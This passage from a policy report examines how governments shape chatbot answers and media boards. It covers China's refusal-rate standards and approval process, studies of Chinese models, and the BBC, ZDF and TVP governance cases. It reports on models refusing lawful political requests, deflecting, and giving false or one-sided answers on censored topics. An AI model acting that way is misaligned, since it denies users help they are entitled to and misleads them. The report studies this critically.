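A director could plausibly give the government influence beyond those orders. Regulators often act after a product has launched and drawn complaints, whereas a director may see plans while managers can still change them. At a chatbot company, a director might object before training begins, while staff are still deciding which answers to reward. A director can also help choose who interprets China's content rules, which are often so broad that a cautious chief editor will remove far more than a bold one.

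Selling the stake may also benefit the company. Refusing would be risky for a business that depends on government licenses. After the sale, managers can privately ask the government's director on the board whether a new feature will cause trouble, and the regulator has some reason to defend a company that its own official helps oversee. This protection is limited because a 1% shareholder can't bind the rest of the government.

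A director appointed by the US government would have less power behind each request, because US officials can't lawfully close a chatbot for describing a massacre. But the seat might add more to the government's influence over a chatbot's answers than Wu's seat added to Beijing's influence over Douyin. Chinese regulators can already order a company to remove such a description without holding a board seat, and the US government has no such general power.

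## How Chinese state rules appear as chatbot refusals

Chinese regulators tell chatbot developers how often a model should refuse. Under the current standard, a model offered to the public in mainland China should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a set of permitted ones. The state therefore writes part of the model specification, even if it owns no shares in the developer.

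### The law and the tests

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require public chatbots to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". They ban obscenity, false information, and content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model by retraining or similar means, and report it to the authorities. In serious cases, regulators can suspend the service. The measures don't apply to models that a company or university develops but doesn't offer to the mainland public.

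National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003, turned broad phrases such as "harming the nation's image" into tests engineers could use. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard with nearly the same numbers, took effect on 1 November 2025. Both documents list 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist core values, ranging from subversion to pornography, nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable medical answers.

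The developer writes three banks of test questions and samples from each:

| Questions | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

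The last test allows the model to refuse at most 5% of acceptable questions, or 15 in a sample of 300. Without this limit, a developer could pass by having its model refuse anything that sounded political. The developer also can't use only uncontroversial questions, because the bank must include at least 20 on each of 13 subjects, among them China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. These subjects are close to the forbidden ones, so the model has to learn to tell an ordinary question about the political system from an attack on it.

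A chatbot that won't discuss Chinese history is a poor product, and some Chinese officials worry that too much regulation would leave the country with second-tier AI, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

The tests have gaps. The forbidden bank needs only 20 questions on separatism, and a random sample of 300 from a bank of 500 would contain about 12 of them. Since a model may answer up to 15 forbidden questions, it could in theory answer all those about separatism and still pass if it refused the rest. Neither document includes refusal among its defined terms, so a vague reply that repeats the official position might count as an answer. If it does, developers would have a reason to train models to answer evasively on permitted but delicate subjects.

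The standard is also only recommended, not legally binding. The 2025 version moved the 95% and 5% marks to an appendix labeled "for reference", though its main text still requires models to refuse "obviously extreme" questions and answer all others. In practice, regulators seem to expect more than the published numbers. Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a pseudonymous explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, advises developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97% and prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) quotes higher figures that The Wall Street Journal reported that year: 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model will decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

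The organizations that drafted the 2025 standard include the developers DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba's cloud company and MiniMax, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies may have pushed for the limit on refusals, which protects their products, but the drafting discussions aren't public.

### How a developer gets a model approved

Lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024 described it to Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Their accounts differ in places, and procedures were changing from month to month, but a typical approval went roughly like this:

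1. The company registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. It runs the tests and writes a safety assessment. Under the 2024 rules, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance must sign it.
3. It submits the assessment with its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training examples, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
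4. It gives test accounts to the provincial office of the internet regulator, and officials or an outside agency question the model.
5. If the regulator dislikes the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.

Scholars disagree about whether to call this filing process a registration or a license. The regulator publishes only successful filings, and one lawyer said that a company can't really fail, because it can always change the model and try again. But the company can't launch until an official is satisfied, so the process works much like a license. In effect, the regulator can veto model releases, a power that a golden share could also give a government shareholder.

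Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives a total of 796 filed services by 28 February 2026, up from 190 in August 2024. Another 481 applications built on filed models had completed a simpler registration. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still describes the two separate filings for algorithms and generative models.

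The regulator keeps in contact with companies after it approves a model and the model launches, and developers must have procedures for reassessing a model after an important update. New rules can also directly affect deployment decisions. In July 2026 China introduced rules for companion chatbots to limit emotional dependency. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) notes that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had recently announced they were suspending their AI agent features.

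### Where developers build in the refusals

State rules apply at every stage of development. Before collecting text from a source such as a website, the developer must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The developer then filters all the collected text. Passing the assessment requires at least 96% of a manually checked sample of 4,000 items to be clean.

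In later training, when the developer rewards some answers over others, the standard requires the people who label examples to follow written safety rules and at least one reviewer to approve each safety example. It suggests fine-tuning the model on these examples and on a bank of questions known to produce risky answers.

As a last step, the developer filters what users type, using classifiers and a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords that it updates at least weekly. The 2024 document told providers to take measures such as suspending service when someone entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets the provider set the number.

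Filters are the cheapest of these controls because they don't require retraining. In April 2024, Alibaba argued for looser rules on training data and more restrictions on output. But the standard requires at least 90% of model-generated content to be free of the listed risks, and it defines that content as the model's direct output before any other processing. A developer with an unrestricted model and a very good filter should therefore fail. If companies follow the rule, part of the censorship is in the model's weights and remains when someone else downloads and runs the model.

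Researchers have found signs of control in models' weights and outside them. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to several models. DeepSeek-R1's answers on DeepSeek's own service differed clearly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not. On 100 questions about American politics, the two versions gave almost indistinguishable answers. This suggests DeepSeek applied much of the control in its own service.

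Other research locates at least some of R1's censorship in the model's weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about Taiwan, cites a finding that the censorship persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on R1's answers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature in both R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 and associates it with alignment to the Chinese government. The results for the Amazon copy are hard to reconcile with this research, unless the copy's remaining slant was too mild for the comparison to detect. DeepSeek probably used both methods, in proportions that outsiders can't measure well.

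### How often Chinese models refuse

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) is the most direct comparison of Chinese and foreign models on Chinese politics. Pan and Xu collected 145 questions about events censored on social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of blocked Wikipedia pages. They asked nine models each question 100 times, in Chinese and, with one exception, in English.

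When prompted in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Most of the models date from 2023, and the newest from early 2025, so these rates don't describe current chatbots. The researchers used the models through APIs, so they may have missed censorship in the consumer apps. In manual tests, they found that services could shut down conversations and suspend accounts.

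Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with questions designed to show what triggers a refusal. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as drafting a statement or organizing a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

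Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 together refused 86% of the English requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for instance, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels for petitions in Chinese cities. The American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) refused 23% of the requests set in China, 0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 0.3% of those set in an invented place.

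The Chinese models also refused requests that involved mobilizing others more often than requests that only expressed a view (60% versus 33%). Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 54% of mobilization requests and 24% of opinion requests. This matches older research on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could lead people to organize.

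The models were less tolerant than those censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anybody. Liu and colleagues then asked the Chinese models to classify the same requests rather than help with them. The three that completed the task correctly classified 95% of the critical statements as not mobilizing anyone. The models could therefore distinguish criticism from organizing, but often refused both. The 5% limit doesn't prevent this, because a developer can put criticism in the forbidden bank by classifying it as harm to the national image.

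Liu and colleagues found a less distinct pattern when they compared 58 harmful political requests with 58 harmful nonpolitical ones. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider on the political requests, but randomly dividing the eight models into two groups would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. Chinese models are much easier to distinguish from American ones by how they treat China than by how they treat politics in general.

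High refusal rates can also look like good safety work. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will assist with information campaigns, included claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests with benign claims but only 18% of those with China-critical claims. Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% of the benign requests and 83% of the China-critical ones. A benchmark that counted every refusal as a success would give DeepSeek a higher score for its political censorship.

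### Evasive and false answers

Users who get a refusal know that something is missing, but they may not notice an inaccurate answer. Pan and Xu counted completely inaccurate answers separately and found them in about 22% of DeepSeek's responses, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan, which refused most often, was completely inaccurate only about 8% of the time. Ranking these models by refusals alone would therefore understate the problem with DeepSeek.

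Some inaccurate answers disputed the question, such as one objecting that no official information described Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main fact, such as one about internet censorship that omitted the Great Firewall and said the government manages the internet according to law. A few were invented, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Invented answers aren't necessarily deliberate, since models also make up facts about people they know little about. But a reader who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to suspect censorship.

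When Liu and colleagues repeated their test in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests by pointing to official channels or giving heavily qualified help, compared with 2% in English. The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about a foreign country also shrank, from 62 percentage points in English to about 20 in Chinese. Deflections explain only part of that change. An auditor who counted only refusals would miss much of the censorship that Chinese-speaking users encounter.

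Other answers are complete but one-sided. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots in simplified Chinese, using accounts set to New York. The chatbots repeated the government's official wording when questions touched on the legitimacy of one-party rule or on the current leadership. Such answers would pass a test that counts refusals, and they presumably contain none of the political risks on the government's list.

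### Training data or instructions

Chinese models might avoid these subjects even if nobody had ordered it. Decades of censorship have removed mentions of many protests and dissidents from the Chinese internet, and state media supply part of the text that remains. A model trained on that text would contain less information about Liu Xiaobo and more about the official view of Taiwan.

Pan and Xu compared languages to test whether Chinese text was the main cause of the refusals. If it were, models from any country should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that Chinese models aren't just weaker or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 measures took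 effect, also refused far less than the others. However, it has academic origins, and one early model isn't enough to establish what the measures changed.

The American models refused 23% of requests set in China and almost none set elsewhere, although no Chinese regulator had approved them. This suggests another cause: the models may have learned that organizing a petition in Beijing can be dangerous for the user. Some of the Chinese models' refusals could have the same cause, but it is unlikely to explain a refusal rate of 86%.

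Training data and instructions also overlap, because the standard requires developers to filter the data. In a 2025 campaign, the internet regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages. If a model trained on the remaining text lacks information about a protest, that gap is partly the result of a government order.

### State-owned developers in Russia and the Gulf

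There is little evidence from outside China on whether state ownership increases refusals beyond the effect of regulation. Russia offers the best comparison. GigaChat comes from Sberbank, a majority state-owned bank, while YandexGPT comes from Yandex, a mostly private company. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports very high refusal rates for both when asked about political figures in Russian. If state ownership mattered much more than Russian law and politics, GigaChat's refusal rate should differ from YandexGPT's, but it doesn't clearly do so. Some of the refusals also occurred because the model didn't recognize the person.

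Abu Dhabi's government funds the institute that develops the Falcon models, so Falcon would be a useful test of how a state developer's models behave without China's refusal quotas. Little has been published on which political questions Falcon refuses. In the nearest comparison, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and measured how favorable the descriptions were. Models from Arabic countries, China, Russia and the West differed in their ideological positions. But the study measured praise and criticism rather than refusals, and it grouped models by region rather than by owner, so it can't show whether a government that owns a developer has given it instructions or whether the model absorbed local views from its training data.

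### Refusals without a state shareholder

DeepSeek is better evidence on the effect of state ownership than any of these foreign models. It took no outside money until June 2026, so the version that Pan and Xu tested in 2025 came from a company in which the state had no shares or board seat. Even so, regulation shaped that version's answers, and it refused more than a third of their questions.

ByteDance has a state director at one of its subsidiaries. Its chatbot Doubao was the only Chinese model in Liu and colleagues' study that refused some requests even when asked only to classify them, and it refused only those about political mobilization in China. The director may have influenced this, but a more cautious engineer could also explain it, and one model isn't enough to tell.

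None of these studies proves how much of a model's refusal rate comes from the rules, but the rules do show that a government can set a numerical target for refusals and make a product's release depend on meeting it. A government with that power would gain little from a board seat when it is willing to list the subjects it wants refused in a standard. The seat would be more useful for a request that officials didn't want to put in writing.

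## The BBC's charter and its government-appointed board members

British ministers choose more than a third of the BBC's board, but no board member may take instructions from them. Chinese regulators, by contrast, can dictate much of what a chatbot refuses without holding any board seats.

The BBC has no shareholders. It exists under a Royal Charter, which the monarch grants on ministers' advice. The current charter runs from the start of 2017 to 31 December 2027 (UK government, *BBC Charter*). A framework agreement between the culture secretary and the BBC adds detail but can't contradict the charter. The UK government (2016) published the agreement alongside the charter and updated it in 2022 and 2025.

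### Who chooses the board

The board has 14 members, four of whom are BBC executives.

| Members | Who chooses them | Who can remove them early |
|---|---|---|
| The chair | Ministers, after an open competition and a hearing before MPs | Ministers, if the culture secretary judges the chair unable, unfit or unwilling to serve |
| One member each for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland | Ministers, from a selection panel's candidates; the devolved governments must agree to the last three | Ministers, on the same grounds |
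| Five other non-executives | The board | Two thirds of the non-executives |
| The director-general and three other executives | The board | The board, if the chair proposes it |

Ministers therefore choose five members, three short of a majority. The chair is by far the most important of the five. Only the chair can propose dismissing the director-general. The chair also leads the committee that nominates candidates for the nine seats ministers don't fill.

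Ministers can't dismiss their appointees for disagreeing with them, at least on paper, and they can't dismiss the director-general at all. Brazil's presidents had much more power over the chief executives of Petrobras. But a BBC term normally lasts up to four years, and ministers decide whether the chair and the four national members get a second term, which gives those who want to stay some reason to keep ministers happy.

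The charter doesn't bar former political aides from the board or limit their number, whereas Germany caps the share of state members on the boards of its broadcaster ZDF.

### Who decides what to broadcast

The charter requires the BBC to be independent, particularly in its editorial and creative decisions, subject to the law and the charter's other terms. It also gives each board member a personal duty to exercise independent judgment, "neither seeking nor taking instructions from Government Ministers or any other person". American broadcasting law also uses this kind of rule, known as a firewall. The duty applies to all members, including those chosen by ministers, but it doesn't stop a minister from telephoning a member or require either of them to record the call.

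The director-general is both chief executive and editor-in-chief, with final responsibility for individual editorial decisions, such as whether to broadcast a particular documentary. The board sets the BBC's general direction and the standards for its output, and it can hold the director-general to account afterwards. For example, it could adopt a rule against edits that change the meaning of a speech, and dismiss a director-general who tolerated such edits.

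The line between setting direction and making editorial decisions is vague. For example, a board that set a "direction" of covering a certain war less would be close to editing the news, and the charter does not expressly forbid this.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, supervises the BBC from outside. A viewer normally has to complain to the BBC first and can then go to Ofcom, which can fine the BBC or order it to correct a breach. The board must obey Ofcom's order even if it thinks the order conflicts with the charter, though it can also challenge it in court.

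### Robbie Gibb and the resignations of November 2025

Robbie Gibb, a former BBC journalist, ran communications for the Conservative prime minister Theresa May until 2019. Less than two years later, another Conservative government appointed him to the BBC's board as the member for England. The Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) lists him as a member of the board's editorial guidelines and standards committee. The standards committee had only about four members, so one person could have far more influence there than on the full board.

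Michael Prescott advised this committee from outside the BBC until he resigned in the summer of 2025. According to The JC (2025), he then set out his complaints in a 19-page memo because he believed the BBC's problems with bias were getting worse and it wasn't dealing with them properly. The memo leaked in early November.

Its most damaging charge concerned an episode about Donald Trump on *Panorama*, the BBC's main current affairs program. The episode had joined separate parts of his speech of 6 January 2021, which made him seem to tell supporters that he would walk to the US Capitol with them to "fight like hell".

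Within a week of the leak, the director-general, Tim Davie, and the head of news, Deborah Turness, had resigned. The BBC's chair, Samir Shah, wrote to MPs the next day and accepted that there had been editorial failings, according to the culture secretary's statement in Westminster Brief. Trump threatened to sue for $1 billion.

Some reports described the departures as a boardroom coup led by Gibb. He told MPs on 24 November that this was "complete nonsense", The Independent reported. Shah told the same hearing that he had spent a great deal of time trying to keep Davie, who had the board's full confidence throughout. Prescott thought Davie had a "blind spot" about editorial failings. Prescott denied that party politics motivated the memo and spoke of "serious and systemic problems", according to LBC. But he told MPs that he did not think the BBC was institutionally biased, the BBC reported.

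Gibb's critics accepted that the edit was bad but thought the people judging it were a greater danger. Prospect's *The real threat to BBC impartiality* (2025) argues that the biggest risks of bias are in the boardroom, not the newsroom. The Conservative MP Julian Lewis (2025), in *DCMS*, a speech to the Commons, replied that Gibb was one of 13 members at the time and that whoever had tampered with Trump's words was to blame.

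Lewis is right about the edit, which was misleading regardless of who complained about it. His count of board members is less convincing, because a member of a small standards committee can influence which complaints the other directors hear about. It's unclear from the public evidence how hard Gibb pressed his colleagues in private.

If Shah's account is accurate, nobody used the formal route for dismissing a director-general. That route starts with a proposal from the chair, and Shah wanted Davie to stay. The BBC lost its editor-in-chief even though the charter's protection against dismissal was not breached.

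The committee of MPs, which has since changed its name, then examined the whole charter. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) called for an end to political appointments to the board, to make the BBC more independent in fact and in perception. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, had expressed a similar view in July in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). She said she had no personal problem with any of the four national members, but that having ministers choose them had seriously damaged the BBC's reputation and its staff's confidence in their leaders. She also thought the BBC's leadership had been far too slow to recognize and deal with several editorial failures, including the *Panorama* edit.

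Shah has since reformed the standards committee. In June 2026 the new director-general, Matt Brittin, gained a deputy, Rhodri Talfan Davies, who is responsible for editorial strategy and sits on the board, according to Advanced Television's *Talfan Davies named BBC Deputy Director-General* (2026). Nandy told MPs it was too early to say whether these changes were enough.

### Raising a concern and directing coverage

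The board sets editorial standards, so a member who points out that a documentary misquoted a president is doing the board's job, but one who tells an editor to drop the documentary is taking over the director-general's. Whether a member has stayed within the board's role depends partly on whether they cite a published standard and on who decides what happens next. Prescott's memo does reasonably well by these criteria because it set out alleged failures for the board to deal with.

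An earlier episode involving Gibb looks worse. In 2021 the Financial Times reported that he had messaged the BBC's then head of news that she could not give the journalist Jess Brammar a senior post, because it would shatter the government's trust in the BBC. If the report is right, Gibb tried to block an individual appointment because it would displease the government, not on editorial grounds. Brammar got the job, so managers could evidently ignore a board member, but a more junior manager, or one who needed the board's support that month, might have complied.

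Selective complaints are harder to judge. A member might raise only errors that hurt one party. Even if every complaint were accurate and legitimate, editors would learn which subjects lead to an investigation and might start to avoid them. A government-appointed director at an AI company could do the same by reporting every false statement a chatbot made against the government and none in its favor. Colleagues would notice the pattern only if someone recorded who complained about what. The BBC's board must publish its minutes, which could help, but it may leave out anything that freedom of information law would let it withhold.

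### The licence fee and the expiry date

Ministers' strongest powers over the BBC, such as setting the licence fee, don't depend on anyone they appoint. The fee is an annual charge of £180 on households that watch live television or the BBC's streaming service, and it provides most of the BBC's money. The culture secretary sets it after consulting the BBC and assessing its needs.

Nandy told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee that governments have frozen the licence fee more often than not over the past 15 years or so, although she has raised it with inflation. The BBC also has to pay for free licences for some people over 75. The director-general estimates that the BBC has lost more than £1 billion in income over a decade.

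A fee freeze is a clumsy way to punish one report, because it takes money from drama and children's programs as well as news. But managers who will soon need a new settlement have good reason to avoid a quarrel with the minister who decides it. Nandy herself ruled out funding the BBC from general taxation because of the risk of political interference. She was also wary of letting an independent body set the fee, because people are obliged to pay it and she thought elected politicians should answer for it.

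The same minister sometimes comments on the BBC's output. Nandy told MPs that she had found it very uncomfortable to challenge the BBC publicly over particular failures, and that editorial decisions were not for the government. She also mentioned private discussions with the BBC about another recent case. These interventions may all have been justified, but they came from the person who sets the BBC's income and is drafting its next charter. The OECD advises governments to avoid this kind of mixed role.

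The BBC's right to operate under its charter ends when the charter expires, unless the monarch continues it on ministers' advice. The present charter requires a public consultation and a debate in both Houses of Parliament before a new one is granted, but it doesn't require a vote. A government could therefore use a renewal to weaken the independence clause or take more board seats without passing an act of Parliament.

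The charter's fixed term also protects the BBC. Six prime ministers have held office under this charter, and it does not allow a prime minister to rewrite it alone before it expires.

### The proposals for 2028

The government wants a new charter in force by 1 January 2028. As of July, it planned to publish firm proposals by the end of 2026, after a consultation that drew more than 120,000 responses. Nandy told MPs that she wanted to stop choosing the four national members and would almost certainly give staff representatives seats on the board. Ministers would still appoint the chair, because somebody has to answer to Parliament for the BBC.

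Nandy would give up appointing four ordinary board members but keep the one appointment with special powers over the director-general. The BBC asked for further changes, such as a clearly defined and transparent process for choosing all board members, including the chair.

Nandy has also promised a permanent charter, under which the BBC's existence would no longer be up for renewal every ten years. Governments would still renegotiate its remit, structure and funding each decade. When an MP suggested that this made no practical difference, she agreed, except about the BBC's right to exist. She accepted that a later government could still cause "enormous vandalism".

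The Media Reform Coalition's *A permanent Charter is not enough to stop government control* (2026) argues that permanence won't protect the BBC unless ministers also lose their powers over the charter, appointments and funding. Most MPs wouldn't go that far, but the paper is right that a permanent BBC with a frozen income would remain vulnerable.

The BBC's future funding was still undecided in early December 2026. Inquisitr's *Netflix subscribers would pay £180 BBC licence fee under Nandy plan* (2026) relays a report that Nandy wanted to extend the fee to streaming subscribers from 2028. *Can Andy Burnham solve the BBC's funding fix?* (Timson, 2026) reports that the cabinet split over the idea and that the Trump administration objected that it would harm American companies. A levy on every household, which Nandy had ruled out in July, was back under discussion.

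### What an AI company could copy

The BBC's division of work between its board and its editor-in-chief would transfer best to an AI company. The company could give one named executive final responsibility for the model specification, the system prompts and the filters. The board could dismiss that person but not dictate particular answers, and no director could take instructions from a government.

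The company would have to separate standards from decisions more carefully than the BBC does, because one sentence in a specification can affect millions of conversations, while a documentary is a single item. A board could reasonably set a standard such as "Treat political parties even-handedly", but "Decline questions about the minister's trial" is an editorial decision, even if it is worded as a general rule. The company should probably also keep a government-appointed director off any small committee that reviews the model's behavior, because Gibb's place on the standards committee caused suspicion.

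The specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic publish are equivalent to the BBC's published guidelines. A director who disliked an answer could be asked which rule it broke, and outsiders could check the reply. AI companies have no equivalent of Ofcom, an outside body that can rule on a complaint and order a remedy. Such a body would have a harder job than Ofcom, because a chatbot may slant its answer to one user and not to the next, whereas everyone who watched *Panorama* saw the same edit. The body would need to ask the model the same question many times and see the system prompt that was in use when the user complained.

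Other parts of the BBC's design work only because it has no private owners. Its board members are the corporation's only members, so no shareholder can vote them out, sue them over lost profits or change the rules that protect the editor. At an ordinary company, an owner with enough votes could delete those rules and then replace the executive they protected. To prevent this, the company would need to require that any change to the rules have the consent of someone independent of both the owners and the government.

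The ban on instructions from "any other person" would also be awkward, because directors often consult the investors who nominated them. A ban that covered only governments would be easier for investors to accept, but it would leave a controlling owner free to do what Musk did with Grok.

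## Germany's limit on state members at ZDF and Poland's use of its shares in TVP

German public broadcasters, unlike the BBC, must limit people who hold political power or compete for it to a third of the seats on their supervisory councils. The Federal Constitutional Court set this limit in 2014, after politicians had forced out the editor-in-chief of ZDF, one of Germany's national broadcasters. A limit on seats would have made little difference at TVP, Poland's state television company, because the treasury owns all of its shares, and in December 2023 a minister used them to replace the board in a single day.

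### How ZDF lost its editor-in-chief

Germany's 16 states run ZDF jointly under a treaty. Two councils supervise its director-general, who is responsible for the programs. In 2009 the Television Council had 77 members, who set program guidelines and elected the director-general. The Administrative Council had 14 members, who oversaw the management and the budget. Five of the 14 represented state governments and one represented the federal government, while the Television Council elected the other eight. The director-general needed nine of the Administrative Council's 14 votes to appoint an editor-in-chief or renew the editor's contract.

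In 2009 ZDF's director-general, Markus Schächter, wanted to keep the editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, for another five years. Roland Koch, the conservative premier of Hesse and a member of ZDF's Administrative Council, led the opposition, according to DW's *Political football* (2009). The council split seven to seven on 27 November, leaving Brender two votes short, according to the corrected tally in *No contract extension for ZDF editor-in-chief Nikolaus Brender* (2009), a statement by the press freedom group IPI. IPI's director said the decision "reeks of political interference".

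Koch cited falling audiences. Ratings are a proper concern for a supervisory council, but the person responsible for ZDF's programs wanted Brender to stay, and Brender was known for resisting political pressure. Koch's side may not have gotten a more obedient editor. Brender's successor, Peter Frey, had openly criticized the council's treatment of Brender, according to a state premier quoted by DW. Still, any later editor would know that politicians could end their tenure.

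That premier was Kurt Beck, a Social Democrat from Rhineland-Palatinate who also sat on the council and strongly supported Brender. Government representatives therefore cast at most five of the seven votes against Brender, and members elected by the Television Council cast the rest, so party loyalty explains the vote better than government office does.

Beck then tried to persuade the other premiers to reform the ZDF treaty. After they failed to agree in March 2010, he announced that he would ask the Constitutional Court to review the treaty (Bron, 2010, *Rhineland-Palatinate Prime Minister Planning Application to Check Constitutionality of ZDF State Treaty*). Hamburg's government later brought a similar case.

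### Why the court chose a third

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 25 March 2014* (2014) starts from the freedom of broadcasting in Germany's constitution. The court held that this freedom exists so that people can form their own opinions, which requires programs that reflect the range of views in society. The councils that supervise those programs must therefore draw members from many parts of society.

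The judges allowed politicians to sit on the councils because the state creates public broadcasters and must make sure they have enough money, and because a diverse council should hear politicians' views among others. But the state is responsible only for the broadcaster's structure, not its programs, so members without political power must have the controlling influence on each council.

The court wanted to prevent politicians from deciding or blocking anything by acting together, and to make joint action less likely, so a bare majority of members independent of the state would not have been enough. ZDF (2011) had argued in its brief that the state's representatives were divided and did not act as a bloc. The Brender vote partly supports ZDF, since premiers voted on both sides.

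However, nearly all members of the Television Council, including those from churches, unions and charities, belonged to one of two "circles of friends". These informal groups, one for each main political camp, agreed on their positions before the council met. In a dissent, Justice Andreas Paulus wrote that only one member stayed outside the circles, and that anyone who did so gave up all influence. A politician in such a group could influence many votes besides their own. The court saw no effective way to regulate private meetings, so it limited the number of politicians on the council. For each state-linked member, a council must have at least two members without state links.

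The constitution mentions no such fraction, and the judges could have defended a somewhat lower one. Paulus would have allowed members of governments at most a sixth of the seats on the Television Council and none on the Administrative Council. He argued that ministers shouldn't supervise broadcasters whose job includes monitoring them, and pointed out that nearly all of Germany's regional broadcasters kept ministers off their administrative councils. In Grimm and Maier's *Kontrolle funktioniert nicht* (2014), an interview published two days after the judgment, Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the same court, defended limited participation on the grounds that the state sets up the broadcasters, defines their task and funds them.

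### Who counts as state-linked

The court counts people as state members if they have political decision-making power or compete for an office that carries it. This includes ministers, members of parliament, political appointees and mayors, as well as people whom parties or local governments send to a council. Judges and university representatives don't count, though the state may employ them, because they don't usually compete for political office. Ordinary party members don't count either, but people in leading party posts can't take the seats reserved for members independent of the state.

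By this test, 34 of the Television Council's 77 members (44%) were state-linked. So were six of the Administrative Council's 14 members (43%), enough to block any decision that needed nine votes.

The judgment also restricts how governments choose and control members. State premiers had directly picked 16 members of the Television Council who were supposed to represent areas of society. The court held that people chosen this way weren't independent enough of the state, even if they held no office, so a government couldn't get around the limit by appointing sympathetic people from outside government.

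The ZDF treaty already barred instructions to members, but governments and parties could recall their representatives at any time without giving a reason. The threat of recall could influence a member's vote without any instruction, so the court allowed dismissal only for important reasons. It also applied the one-third limit to committees, because small groups often settle questions before the full council votes. By five votes to three, it required a minimum of openness, including published agendas and either minutes or a substantial account of the discussion.

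### What changed at ZDF

The states signed an amended treaty in June 2015 and explained it in the Rundfunkkommission's *Begründung zum Siebzehnten Staatsvertrag zur Änderung rundfunkrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2015). The Television Council shrank from 77 members to 60 at the start of 2016, according to Observacom's *Public Media in Germany*.

The current text of Gesetze Bayern's *ZDF-Staatsvertrag* (1991) gives governments 20 of the 60 seats on the Television Council and four of the 12 on the Administrative Council. At a third of each council, the states kept the maximum the court allowed. Parties no longer send their own members. Politicians must generally wait 18 months after leaving office before taking an independent seat. A body can recall its representative only for an important reason, and the council decides whether the person loses the seat. The Television Council now normally meets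 in public, but the Administrative Council, which approves senior appointments, does not.

These changes might not have kept Brender in his job. At least seven of the Administrative Council's 12 members must now approve a candidate for director at ZDF. The four state members can't block a candidate alone, as the six could in 2009, but they can with the support of two others. A council that split evenly, as it did over Brender, would still reject the candidate.

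Party ties also extend beyond the official political seats. Stawowy (2025), in *Im öffentlichen Auftrag*, examined the backgrounds of all 772 council members at Germany's public broadcasters. On average, the law reserved 26% of seats for political representatives, but the share rose to 42% when Stawowy also counted other members with party ties. The 42% figure probably overstates party control, since a charity's delegate who belongs to a party may still vote independently, but the 26% figure leaves out delegates who vote with their party.

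### How a Polish minister replaced TVP's board

Until the end of 2015, the National Broadcasting Council (KRRiT), a regulator established by Poland's constitution, appointed TVP's supervisory board. After the Law and Justice party (PiS) won power, it passed a law that ended the board members' terms and let the treasury minister appoint and dismiss their successors. In January 2016 the minister put a PiS politician, Jacek Kurski, in charge of TVP. A second law that year gave the power to appoint and dismiss board members to a new National Media Council, on which PiS had a majority.

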